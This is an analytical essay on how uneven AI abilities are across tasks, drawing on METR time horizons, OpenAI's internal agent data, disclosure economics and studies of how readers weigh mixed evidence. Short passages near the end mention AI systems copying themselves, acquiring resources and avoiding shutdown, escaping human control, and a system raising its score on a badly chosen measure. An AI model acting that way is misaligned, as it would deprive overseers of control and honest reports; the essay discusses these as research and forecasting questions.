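METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, comes closer to producing an unselected profile. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent (a model that uses tools to complete tasks in many steps) six times on each task, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to how long the task took humans. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve falls to a 50% success rate.

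The horizon alone doesn't show how uneven the agent is. A two-hour horizon could mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, or certain success on half of them and certain failure on the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a result between these two for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

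With a 50% chance of success on every task, GPT-5 would have got the same result six times in a row on only about 3% of them. If we treat the third of tasks with mixed results as coin tosses, differences between tasks account for about two thirds of the variance in single results, and luck for the rest. So GPT-5's performance really did vary a lot across tasks that take people roughly the same time, even though nobody had picked out the best and worst results.

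Part of this unevenness may come from errors in the human times, though. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a task listed at two hours would take most experts more than four, it isn't strange that a model always fails it. The human times are least certain for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its list from 170 tasks to 228 in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

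The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with human time. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of what looks like one model's particular strength or weakness comes from this mismatch between human time and AI difficulty, which many models share.

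### Outside software

METR has found similar growth in other fields, but with different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the range were three orders of magnitude, a system that could manage 16-hour tasks in its best field could manage only one-minute tasks in its worst. This range is expected rather than measured, but the estimate comes from an organization whose headline charts have helped persuade people that AI is advancing quickly.

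METR's November update added longer tasks and some that are harder to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. The models did worse at tasks that call for judgment. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

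AI weaknesses can also change as models improve. In the preset agent tasks of *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), weaker models failed at basic tool use and planning, while stronger ones mostly failed at common-sense reasoning about things the instructions didn't say. The best models still failed about 40% of the tasks, though that figure is from January and probably out of date. The change in the kind of mistake is a reason to doubt that today's list of weaknesses will describe next year's models.

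Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tried to profile underlying abilities instead of tasks. They assembled 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models rated, from 0 to 5, how much each question demands of abilities such as memory, planning and understanding other people. A statistical model then estimated each AI system's level on every ability from the questions it got right and wrong. They compare this to knowing how high a high jumper can jump, which is more useful for predicting the next jump than knowing that the jumper cleared 85% of past attempts.

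Among the six systems profiled, performance varied more across abilities than across model families. You could therefore predict an AI's performance on a task better by knowing which ability the task needs than by knowing who made the AI.

This supports the idea of jaggedness but doesn't measure *J*. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 in working memory is as demanding as level 4 in understanding other minds, or claim that the levels match fixed proportions of the human population. So a system at level 3 in one and level 2 in the other might have the same pattern as a typical person. The test also provides little information about the highest peaks, because no question reached level 5 on any ability and few reached level 4.

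Their method may also make some weaknesses look smaller. They started with 18 abilities, dropped two on which the raters disagreed, and merged the other 16 into eight groups because hard questions tended to demand many abilities at once. If a system is strong at one ability and weak at another in the same group, the profile shows only their combined level.

### Why a general factor doesn't make the profile smooth

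Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is why indexes such as the ECI can put them on a single scale. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, three of the four measures it examined. The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, seemed to explain the acceleration on all three.

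We would expect this if one general factor accounted for most differences between models, but we can't tell from it how much the factor explains. Scores on almost any two benchmarks will correlate when the models span several years, because newer models are better at nearly everything. A stricter test would compare models of the same age and cost.

Even a perfect general factor would be compatible with jaggedness. Researchers find a common factor by comparing models with one another, task by task. To find jaggedness, they compare tasks within one model, using people as the yardstick. Suppose that model *m*'s human-relative score on task *t* is

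$$z_{mt}=a_m+b_t+e_{mt}$$

Here *a* is the model's general ability, *b* is how well the task suits current AI compared with people, and *e* is anything specific to that model on that task. Correlations between tasks don't depend on each task's average across models, so *b* doesn't affect them. General ability raises all of a model's scores by the same amount, so *a* doesn't affect *J*, but *J* depends heavily on *b*.

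Here is an invented example with three models and no peculiarities.

| Model | Mathematics | Summarizing | Reading diagrams | Average | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | +1 | 0 | −2 | −0.33 | 1.25 |
| Middle | +2 | +1 | −1 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Newest | +3 | +2 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.25 |

One factor explains every difference between these models, and scores on any two tasks are perfectly correlated. Yet all three models are equally jagged. The newest has the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses at a higher level, so its score on its worst task is now at the human average.

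Real models won't follow the equation exactly, because training can raise some abilities faster than others. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gained more in visual reasoning than in mathematics, and its illustrative *J* fell. But the equation shows why a rising general score isn't enough to tell whether AI is becoming more even. It also explains why models from different companies can share an embarrassing failure, as when 33 of 53 models never chose to drive to the car wash in ten tries each.

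### Work inside the companies

A test designed for scoring may still be unlike ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how well coding agents do the work that the company's researchers assign them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human intervention 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing code to run models and serve them to users.

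*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the same figures, but its summary restates the second as a 75% failure rate. OpenAI counted only tasks that agents finished without intervention, so agents may have completed some of that 75% with help.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. By October, agents were finishing 35% of such tasks without help. If more than half of the successes still needed help then, over 70% of the tasks succeeded with or without it. The two reports used different methods and periods, so this is only a rough guide to how much lower the success rate is when only unaided successes count.

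The gap between 79% and 25% also doesn't measure jaggedness, since people may find serving code harder than monitoring too. OpenAI's researchers chose what to delegate, so work they considered hopeless for an agent would never enter the data. This could hide some of the tasks AI does worst. The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in OpenAI's September report also left out uncertain outcomes.

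OpenAI's results by task length are more useful here because they hold the estimated human time roughly constant. We can estimate the horizons from each month's two success rates by fitting the kind of curve METR uses, placing each group of tasks at the logarithmic midpoint of its range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
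| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. On this estimate, agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, so the time a task takes a human became a worse predictor of whether an agent would succeed. The 80% figures are fragile because they extrapolate a curve based on two points to tasks much shorter than either. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. If they started giving agents harder tasks, the real improvement was larger.

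Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data like these should change people's forecasts. Naam used models' ECI scores to estimate their METR horizons at 80% success, then compared those estimates with the same models' horizons on real work. The benchmark-based estimate was 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. In a separate comparison for September 1, Naam put the frontier horizon implied by benchmarks at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

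The 12 minutes is close to the estimate in the table, though both depend on OpenAI's data. The 26.7 hours looks too long. METR's best figure for public models in November was 27 hours at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon has to be shorter than its 50% horizon. Some of the enormous ratio therefore probably comes from the extrapolation rather than from any difference between test tasks and real work. This makes the ratio weaker evidence of jaggedness, but it doesn't weaken Naam's case against people who rely on such extrapolations.

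The choice of 80% success also affects how uneven AI looks. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table, which gives a rather different impression from a factor of 133. This comparison is loose because the models and dates differ.

High thresholds are especially sensitive to tasks that no agent could finish alone, perhaps because the request was impossible or lacked a necessary detail. If 15% of assigned tasks were like that, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's post replies to the objection about impossible tasks, but the size of the effect depends on how many of these tasks there are.

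METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. METR's times come from people with little background knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Somebody who already knows the code might finish a two-hour METR task much faster, so a task that takes two hours inside OpenAI may be harder than a two-hour METR task.

Even so, I doubt that these differences explain the whole gap. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring, while much real work has none of these. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Compared with people, AI seems unusually good at clearly specified work.

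### The errors users meet

A fixed list tests every system on the same tasks, but users' tasks differ from the ones on the list. Gans explains the difference by comparing a model to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks it is sure to get right. Between pylons, the model's answers are guesses based on the pylons on either side, and they are worst in the middle of a long span.

Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span on the engineer's list is 5 metres. But a person walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In Gans's full model, which places the pylons at random, the average gap around a user's task is twice the average gap on the list, and the expected squared error is also twice as large.

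Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The walker still spends 80% of the journey on the longer ones, so Gans argues that scaling up a model improves its reliability without changing the shape of its unevenness. This may help explain why models still make baffling mistakes after large improvements in benchmark scores. But "shape" here means proportions. The difference between the two spans falls from 6 metres to 3, so a measure of absolute spread, such as *J*, could also fall.

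Users don't always do worse than the benchmark results suggest, either. The engineer's figure is too low only because it counts long and short spans equally. A benchmark that sampled tasks as users do would avoid this. Another version of the work, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), gives the general condition: losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organization's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

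OpenAI's two success rates show how much the mix of tasks can matter. A team that divided its tasks equally between monitoring and serving code would see 52% unaided success. With 80% serving code it would see 36%, and with 80% monitoring, 68%. Each team would be right about its own experience, even though the agent's profile would be the same in every case. A team that learned where the agent fails could also stop delegating those tasks, and would then see better and more consistent performance than the full profile describes.

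### What fixed lists select

Fixing the tasks in advance stops people from choosing which results to show, but someone still has to choose the tasks. Naam points out that benchmarks favor clear-cut problems because a computer can mark them, and these are often the problems AI does best. ARC Prize's puzzles and adversarially filtered tests, by contrast, favor tasks that AI does badly. A collection with both kinds of test can bring back a milder form of two-tailed selection through the choice of tests.

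Retiring tests that every good model passes instead reduces the measured spread. In the earlier bell-curve example with a true *J* of 1, removing the quarter of tasks on which the system does best would lower its average by 0.42 and reduce *J* to 0.73, making the system look both worse and more even. Adding harder tasks, as METR does to keep up with new models, can change the profile again even if the system stays the same.

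AI still looks substantially uneven when the tasks are fixed in advance. GPT-5 consistently succeeds at some tasks and consistently fails at others that take humans about as long, which is hard to explain by luck or selective anecdotes. The weakness on messy work also appears both in METR's tests and inside OpenAI. The impression that AI is either brilliant or hopeless is less well supported, since GPT-5 had mixed results on a third of those tasks and OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided.

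We can't tell from these measurements whether the famous examples double the true *J*, as they would on a bell curve, or exaggerate it by some other amount. METR has human times for its tasks, but the tasks cover a narrow range of work. Prunty and colleagues cover a wider range but don't yet have human scores to compare with the AI scores. Calculating *J* properly would require giving people and AI the same broad list of tasks, without removing the easy ones.

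## Whether an audience that hears both sides can correct for them

Even without a proper measurement of *J*, a reader who hears from both promoters and failure hunters might work out what each side left out. Courts rely on something similar when they hear opposing lawyers, and economists have studied when it works.

### What silence gives away

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider people who want to influence a decision and can withhold information but can't falsify it. Much of the argument about AI fits this description, since the famous successes and failures mostly happened.

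Suppose many companies each know their own system's score on a test, from 0 to 100, and can publish it or keep quiet. If readers assumed that a silent company had an average score of 50, every company above 50 would publish. Readers would then realize that only the lower scores were hidden and assume that a silent company scored about 25. Companies between 25 and 50 would then publish too, and this would continue until only a company with the worst possible score had nothing to gain by publishing. A sophisticated reader therefore treats silence as bad news, even if no rival reports the score.

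But this reader has to know that the company took the test, which way it wants to push opinion, and that nothing else explains the silence. In AI, something else often does, since companies also leave out tests that their models have nearly mastered, and anyone who assumed the worst about those would be badly wrong. Readers can also infer little about quantities from silence. When OpenAI published its August proofs without saying how many problems it had failed to solve, a suspicious reader could guess that there were many, but not whether there were twenty or two thousand.

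Rivalry can help readers who don't reason this way. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition isn't generally enough to inform an unsophisticated audience, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, restate the key condition for full disclosure, which is that whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. The question of how capable AI is seems to meet this condition. If the public overrates a system, skeptics have a reason to publish failures, and if the public underrates it, promoters have a reason to publish successes. Only an accurate estimate leaves both sides with nothing to correct. This is the strongest argument that failure hunting and showcase selection cancel out, and it doesn't require either side to be fair.

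The argument from opposed interests doesn't work for the spread, though. Suppose readers have the level right but think the system is twice as uneven as it is. Promoters want readers to raise their estimate of the level, and failure hunters want them to lower it. An ordinary result would do neither, so neither side gains by publishing one, even though these readers need ordinary results to correct their view of the spread. Someone else may publish them, such as a research group that reports every score, but the argument gives no reason to expect it.

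### Two papers that slant apart

Audiences have interests too, since people like to read that they were right. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, describe newspapers whose readers want accuracy but also want news that fits their beliefs. A paper receives some data, *d*, adds a slant, *s*, and prints the sum:

$$n=d+s$$

They imagine two newspapers reporting a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3% without printing anything false. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and mentions the 6.3% but not the earlier 6.1%. The other runs "Turnaround in Sight" and mentions the small increase but not the level.

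When all readers share a belief, rival newspapers slant the same way and competition only lowers their prices. When readers disagree, the newspapers divide the audience and slant in opposite directions. Each newspaper becomes less accurate, but someone who reads both, whom Mullainathan and Shleifer call the conscientious reader, gets a more accurate view because the slants tend to offset each other.

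In a simplified version, readers care equally about accuracy and agreement, so a newspaper pleases them most by printing a figure halfway between the data and their belief. One newspaper's readers believe the figure is +1, and the other's believe it is −1. If the data show 0, the newspapers print +0.5 and −0.5, which average to the correct figure of 0.

If the data show 0.4, however, the papers print 0.7 and −0.3, which average 0.2. That average is closer to the truth than either paper, but it is still too low because slanting pulls it toward the middle of what readers already believed. In the full model, the two papers slant even further apart because papers that differ more compete less on price, but the average in this example stays the same. So if an AI system improves faster than either side's followers expected, someone who averages the two sides' claims will underrate it.

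The gap between the two papers is 1.0 in both cases, and it comes entirely from the disagreement between their readers. Nobody would mistake it for a sign that the economy was unstable. But a reader who sees a brilliant AI success next to a ridiculous failure can easily make that kind of mistake about AI, because the two examples concern different tasks and AI really is uneven across tasks.

### When rivals can test each other's claims

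Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition can even reduce what the public learns. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for each patient. Half of the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can run a test that tells every patient whether its drug works for them, or reveal nothing.

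If neither company runs the test, each sells to 25% of patients. If both do, each sells to 34%, because patients who find that a drug works for them buy it. But if only one company runs the test, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore does better by not testing, whatever the other does, so neither tests and patients learn nothing. Both companies would sell more if they agreed to test.

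This changes if each company can also test the other's drug, because each would then want to expose its rival's failures, and everything can come out. Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition, Blackwell-connectedness, is that whatever the others do, each party can bring about on its own any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. When this holds, competition reveals at least as much as collusion would, though that may still be less than everything.

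Public AI models come fairly close to meeting this condition, since a skeptic with an account can run nearly any task on the same model a promoter praises. But few critics could pay for repeated attempts at dozens of open mathematical conjectures. Unreleased models are a bigger obstacle because only the company can test them, just as only the maker can test the drug in the original example.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that everyone sees the result of every test. A company in their model can choose which test to run, but it can't run one twenty times and show only the best result. They assume, too, that nobody can drown out other people's information with useless messages, and that the audience can absorb everything without effort. These simplifications are reasonable for their purposes, but they leave out most of what makes public examples of AI hard to interpret.

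### Getting the spread back from the denominator

A reader who knows how many tasks people searched can do much better. If the results follow a bell curve, the reader can estimate *J* by dividing the gap between the best and worst results by the gap expected when *J* is 1. Here is what a gap of 6.5 human standard deviations implies, ignoring the clipping in the index.

| Different tasks tried | Expected gap if *J* is 1 | *J* implied by a gap of 6.5 |
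|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 0.8 |

If people tried 1,000 tasks, we would expect a gap of 6.5 from a system whose *J* is 1. If they tried only 10, such a system would produce a gap that large less than once in 5,000 times, so the real spread is almost certainly wider. How surprising the same two examples are therefore depends on how many tasks people tried.

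Someone who thinks people tried 10 tasks when they tried 1,000 will make the system look about twice as uneven as it is. The opposite mistake makes it look less than half as uneven as it is. But the expected gap grows so slowly with the number of tasks that a rough guess is often good enough when the search was large. Guessing 100 instead of 1,000 makes *J* only 30% too high. Treating the two examples as the whole profile would give 3.25 instead of 1, so even a bad guess about the number of tasks tried removes most of the exaggeration.

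The two sides need separate denominators if they searched with different effort. Let *B* be the best result from *m* tasks and *W* the worst from *n* tasks, and let *e* be how far the best of that many results should lie above the average when *J* is 1. Then

$$J=\frac{B-W}{e_m+e_n},\qquad \bar z=B-e_mJ$$

The number of tasks each side chose from also affects the estimate of the system's average level, so equal and opposite results don't guarantee that the errors cancel. Suppose a company publishes a result of +3, chosen from 10 tasks (*e* = 1.54), and users publish one of −3, chosen from 1,000 (*e* = 3.24). Then *J* is 6 / 4.78, or about 1.26, and the average is 3 − 1.54 × 1.26, or about +1.1. The system is about one standard deviation better than the average person, but someone who gave both sides equal weight would conclude that the two were equal.

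This arithmetic assumes that scores follow a bell curve. If they were spread evenly between a floor and a ceiling, the best and worst results could never be more than about 3.5 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 6.5 among 1,000 tasks would imply a *J* of about 1.9. A single gap is also a noisy measurement, especially from few tasks. With 10 tasks, luck in which ones people tried would typically throw the estimate off by about a quarter.

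Readers seldom have the numbers, because people who post a chatbot's mistake rarely say how many prompts they tried first, and many probably didn't count.

### How people handle mixed evidence

The reader described so far is willing to treat both sides alike. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested whether people do this, using 48 students. Half supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't.

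Students on both sides found the study they agreed with more convincing and better conducted. Differences in method can't explain this, because the researchers swapped the two studies' methods for half of the students. After reading the same mixed evidence, each group reported moving further toward its original view. Psychologists call the first effect biased assimilation and the second attitude polarization.

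The finding that people judge evidence unevenly has held up better than the finding that their views move apart. In 1993 Arthur Miller and colleagues found that polarization appeared mainly when they asked people how much their views had changed, as Lord and colleagues had, and much less when they compared the views people stated before and after. Lord's experiment also gave every student evidence for both sides, so it couldn't show the effect of either study alone. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock addressed this in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) by randomly assigning people different evidence on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. On the whole, people moved toward the evidence they received, even when it contradicted their views.

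Some biased assimilation is also reasonable. A study that conflicts with a lot of earlier evidence is more likely to be mistaken. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted this, but they criticized people for discounting a study because of their belief and then counting the discounted evidence as further support for that belief.

Even polarization needn't be a mistake. In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed that two people can move apart after seeing the same evidence while both follow the rules of probability. Suppose that two readers think it equally likely that a new AI system can or can't do some job. A promoter says it can and a skeptic says it can't. The first reader thinks that promoters get such questions right 90% of the time and skeptics 60%. The odds that the system can do the job become

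$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}=6$$

which is a probability of 86%. The second reader trusts the two sources the other way round and ends up at 14%. Neither has made an error in the calculation. At least one is wrong about whom to trust, but the two statements alone can't tell them which.

People are tempted to ask "out of how many tries?" only about the AI examples they dislike. In the earlier bell-curve example, a reader who cuts the successes in half as probable flukes but takes the failures at face value will underestimate the system's level by about half a standard deviation. The apparent *J*, however, falls from 2.10 to about 1.6. Prejudice against one side can therefore partly correct the exaggerated jaggedness that comes from hearing both, but this is not a good reason to recommend it, since it gives the reader a worse idea of how good the system is.

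### Months of argument about AI risk

The closest thing to a test of conscientious readers of the AI debate concerns AI's risks rather than its abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. The worried participants were experts in the field, while the unworried ones were mostly superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. An earlier tournament had found large disagreements between similar groups, and the institute ran this project in April and May 2023 to find out why.

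The two sides read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for events that would change their minds. The median expert spent 31 hours on this and the median skeptic of AI risk spent 80. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the unworried group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the work as a study of the limits of such collaboration, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

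The two groups moved toward each other rather than polarizing. The gap between their estimates shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimate. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the other group's at the start and about 210 times at the end. By either measure, a lack of exposure to the other side can't have been the main reason they disagreed.

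More evidence about what AI can do might not have settled the disagreement either. One of the best near-term tests the participants found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. They agreed more about the longer term. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some skeptics of AI risk see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

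Twenty-two people are too few to represent the public, and these people were unusually patient. The result also can't show which group corrected better for what it heard, because nobody knows the right answer to the question about 2100. But few people who read a launch announcement or see a viral blunder will spend 31 hours on the other side's case.

### Agreeing about the present

People with very different information about AI can still agree about what it can do now. In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and the American public mostly the same questions. The two groups largely agreed about AI's current abilities, but 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with only 39% of US adults (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*).

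The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) describes a public sample of 10,980 adults and a staff sample of 1,334. Researchers listed eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional. When the polling company repeated the public survey in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, still less than half the staff figure.

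Anthropic's employees build and use the systems every day, while much of the public relies on news, clips and occasional use. If chosen examples badly distorted people's view of the present state of AI, we might expect the two groups to disagree about it. Their agreement is therefore mildly encouraging, but both groups could be wrong. The survey also compares shares of people, so if many Americans greatly overrate AI and a similar number greatly underrate it, the public's figure can match the staff's while few individuals have an accurate view. The public could also answer "don't know", which 12% to 21% did depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out.

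They also differed about the present when the question was closer to their own work. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Both figures may be accurate, because staff have different jobs and much more practice with AI.

The survey didn't measure how uneven people think AI's abilities are across tasks. Someone can find AI modest now and alarming in the future without thinking it is much better at some tasks than others. For example, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, call the technology "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory".

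### When people see every result

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people mind jaggedness when they can see all of an AI tool's attempts. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool got one, three or five of them wrong, and the errors fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the results and bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

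As expected, more errors led to lower bids. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that errors on easy diagrams, being more surprising, would lower bids more than errors on hard ones. But bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy ones and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

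That is some evidence that people who see the successes along with the failures don't overreact to a silly mistake. But Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which errors on easy tasks lowered people's estimates of accuracy more than errors on hard tasks did, and their own participants' general expectations of AI also fell slightly more after easy errors. So an embarrassing failure may affect what people think of a tool more than whether they will pay to use it. The test was also limited to drawing diagrams, so participants never had to guess from a bad diagram whether the tool could do mathematics.

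The bids also suggest that people don't make full use of a denominator even when they have it. If participants had expected the success rates they had just seen, and cared only about the average payoff, the tool would have been worth 45 cents to them after one error and 25 cents after five. Their bids differed by only 6 cents, not 20. Some of this gap is reasonable, since participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted that they would do it well. They may also have had earlier opinions of AI that seeing ten diagrams didn't change much.

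People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did react to whether the errors fell on easy or hard diagrams. Those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard ones. They also bid about 9 cents less than people who follow AI closely and saw the same errors on easy diagrams. Anthis and colleagues found this while exploring the data, so it needs testing on new data, but it fits their suggestion that people with weaker expectations of AI are more affected when it fails in ways a person wouldn't.

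## How chosen examples are used in arguments about AI risk

A chatbot telling someone to walk to the car wash isn't dangerous in itself, and neither is a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad. People who use such examples to argue about AI risk have to add a claim about what the examples are typical of and how harm would follow. Depending on what they add, they can use the same failure to argue that AI is too weak to be dangerous or that its weakness is a source of danger.

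### Too unreliable to act alone

Some people argue that AI that gets children's questions wrong must be far from outwitting people or escaping their control. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review supplies much of the evidence. For example, researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that language models did substantially worse on simple word problems when an irrelevant detail was added, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Mitchell treats such failures as typical of language models and arguably built into how they learn. She also distrusts forecasts based on benchmarks because jobs are more than collections of separate tasks, and Naam's much shorter time horizons on real work support her view.

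Mitchell writes sympathetically about scholars who compare AI with the printing press or the library instead of with a person. She points out that people who picture AI as an agent that may go "rogue" will want much more aggressive regulation. But she doesn't conclude that AI is safe, and her subtitle refers to "dangerous unknowns".

Morris and colleagues suggest that a highly jagged system may be a specialist that can't carry out a plan across several fields unless people fill in the gaps. That arguably makes it less likely than a smoother system to escape human control. They regard a rising and more even floor of ability as a possible warning sign. By that reasoning, the newer Gemini model in their illustration is more worrying than the older one, because its average is higher and its *J* is lower.

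The arithmetic behind this is simple. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, treats an agent's chance of finishing a job as the product of its chances at each step:

$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{n}q_i$$

Suppose a plan has ten steps and an agent succeeds at each of nine steps 99% of the time. If it also succeeds at the tenth 99% of the time, it finishes the plan in about 90% of attempts. If it succeeds at the tenth only 10% of the time, it finishes in about 9%. A single real weakness can therefore make an otherwise very capable system fail most of the time.

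But the weak step stops the system only while nobody works around it. If a person takes over that step and succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of finishing rises to 87%. Coey expects businesses to do this wherever it is profitable, by redesigning jobs so that AI gets the steps it is good at. Criminals could do the same. An agent with a 9% chance of success per attempt could also keep trying, and 25 independent attempts would give it a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. So the argument supports the claim that an agent will struggle to cause harm alone, where failed attempts get noticed, much better than the claim that nobody can use it to cause harm.

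### Mathematics as a preview

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast because of AI's most impressive results. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

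Patel's main example is mathematics. He says models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems in a high school contest in 2024. In 2025 they won gold at the Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a $1 million reward, in 88 hours.

This history starts at a low point and ends at a high point, which makes progress look faster than it was. In the earlier bell-curve example, someone who compared a system's worst 5% of results one year with its best 5% the next would see a gain of about four standard deviations even if the system had not changed. But the 2024 and 2025 entries both concern contest problems, and the improvement between them is far too large to explain this way, so the trend is real.

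It is harder to tell whether mathematics is typical of other fields. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that these abilities matter less in AI research, where companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better and can run an experiment to find out.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers Cindy Wu's objection that choosing what to measure is most of the work, because a system can raise its score on a badly chosen measure without getting better at what people care about. Patel points to measures that would be hard to score well on without general ability, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen.

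Another critic said he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel partly agreed. He thinks current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He therefore treats AI's best results as typical of work with checkable results, not of its abilities in general. He believes AI research is similar enough to such work that narrow progress there will lead to general progress later. Everyday failures don't refute this view, but evidence that AI research depends mainly on judgment nobody can check would count heavily against it.

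Patel also cites evidence that doesn't depend on a hand-picked success. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-scoped tasks about twice as fast as a year before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic decided what counts as leading, but the figure is a share of all the work.

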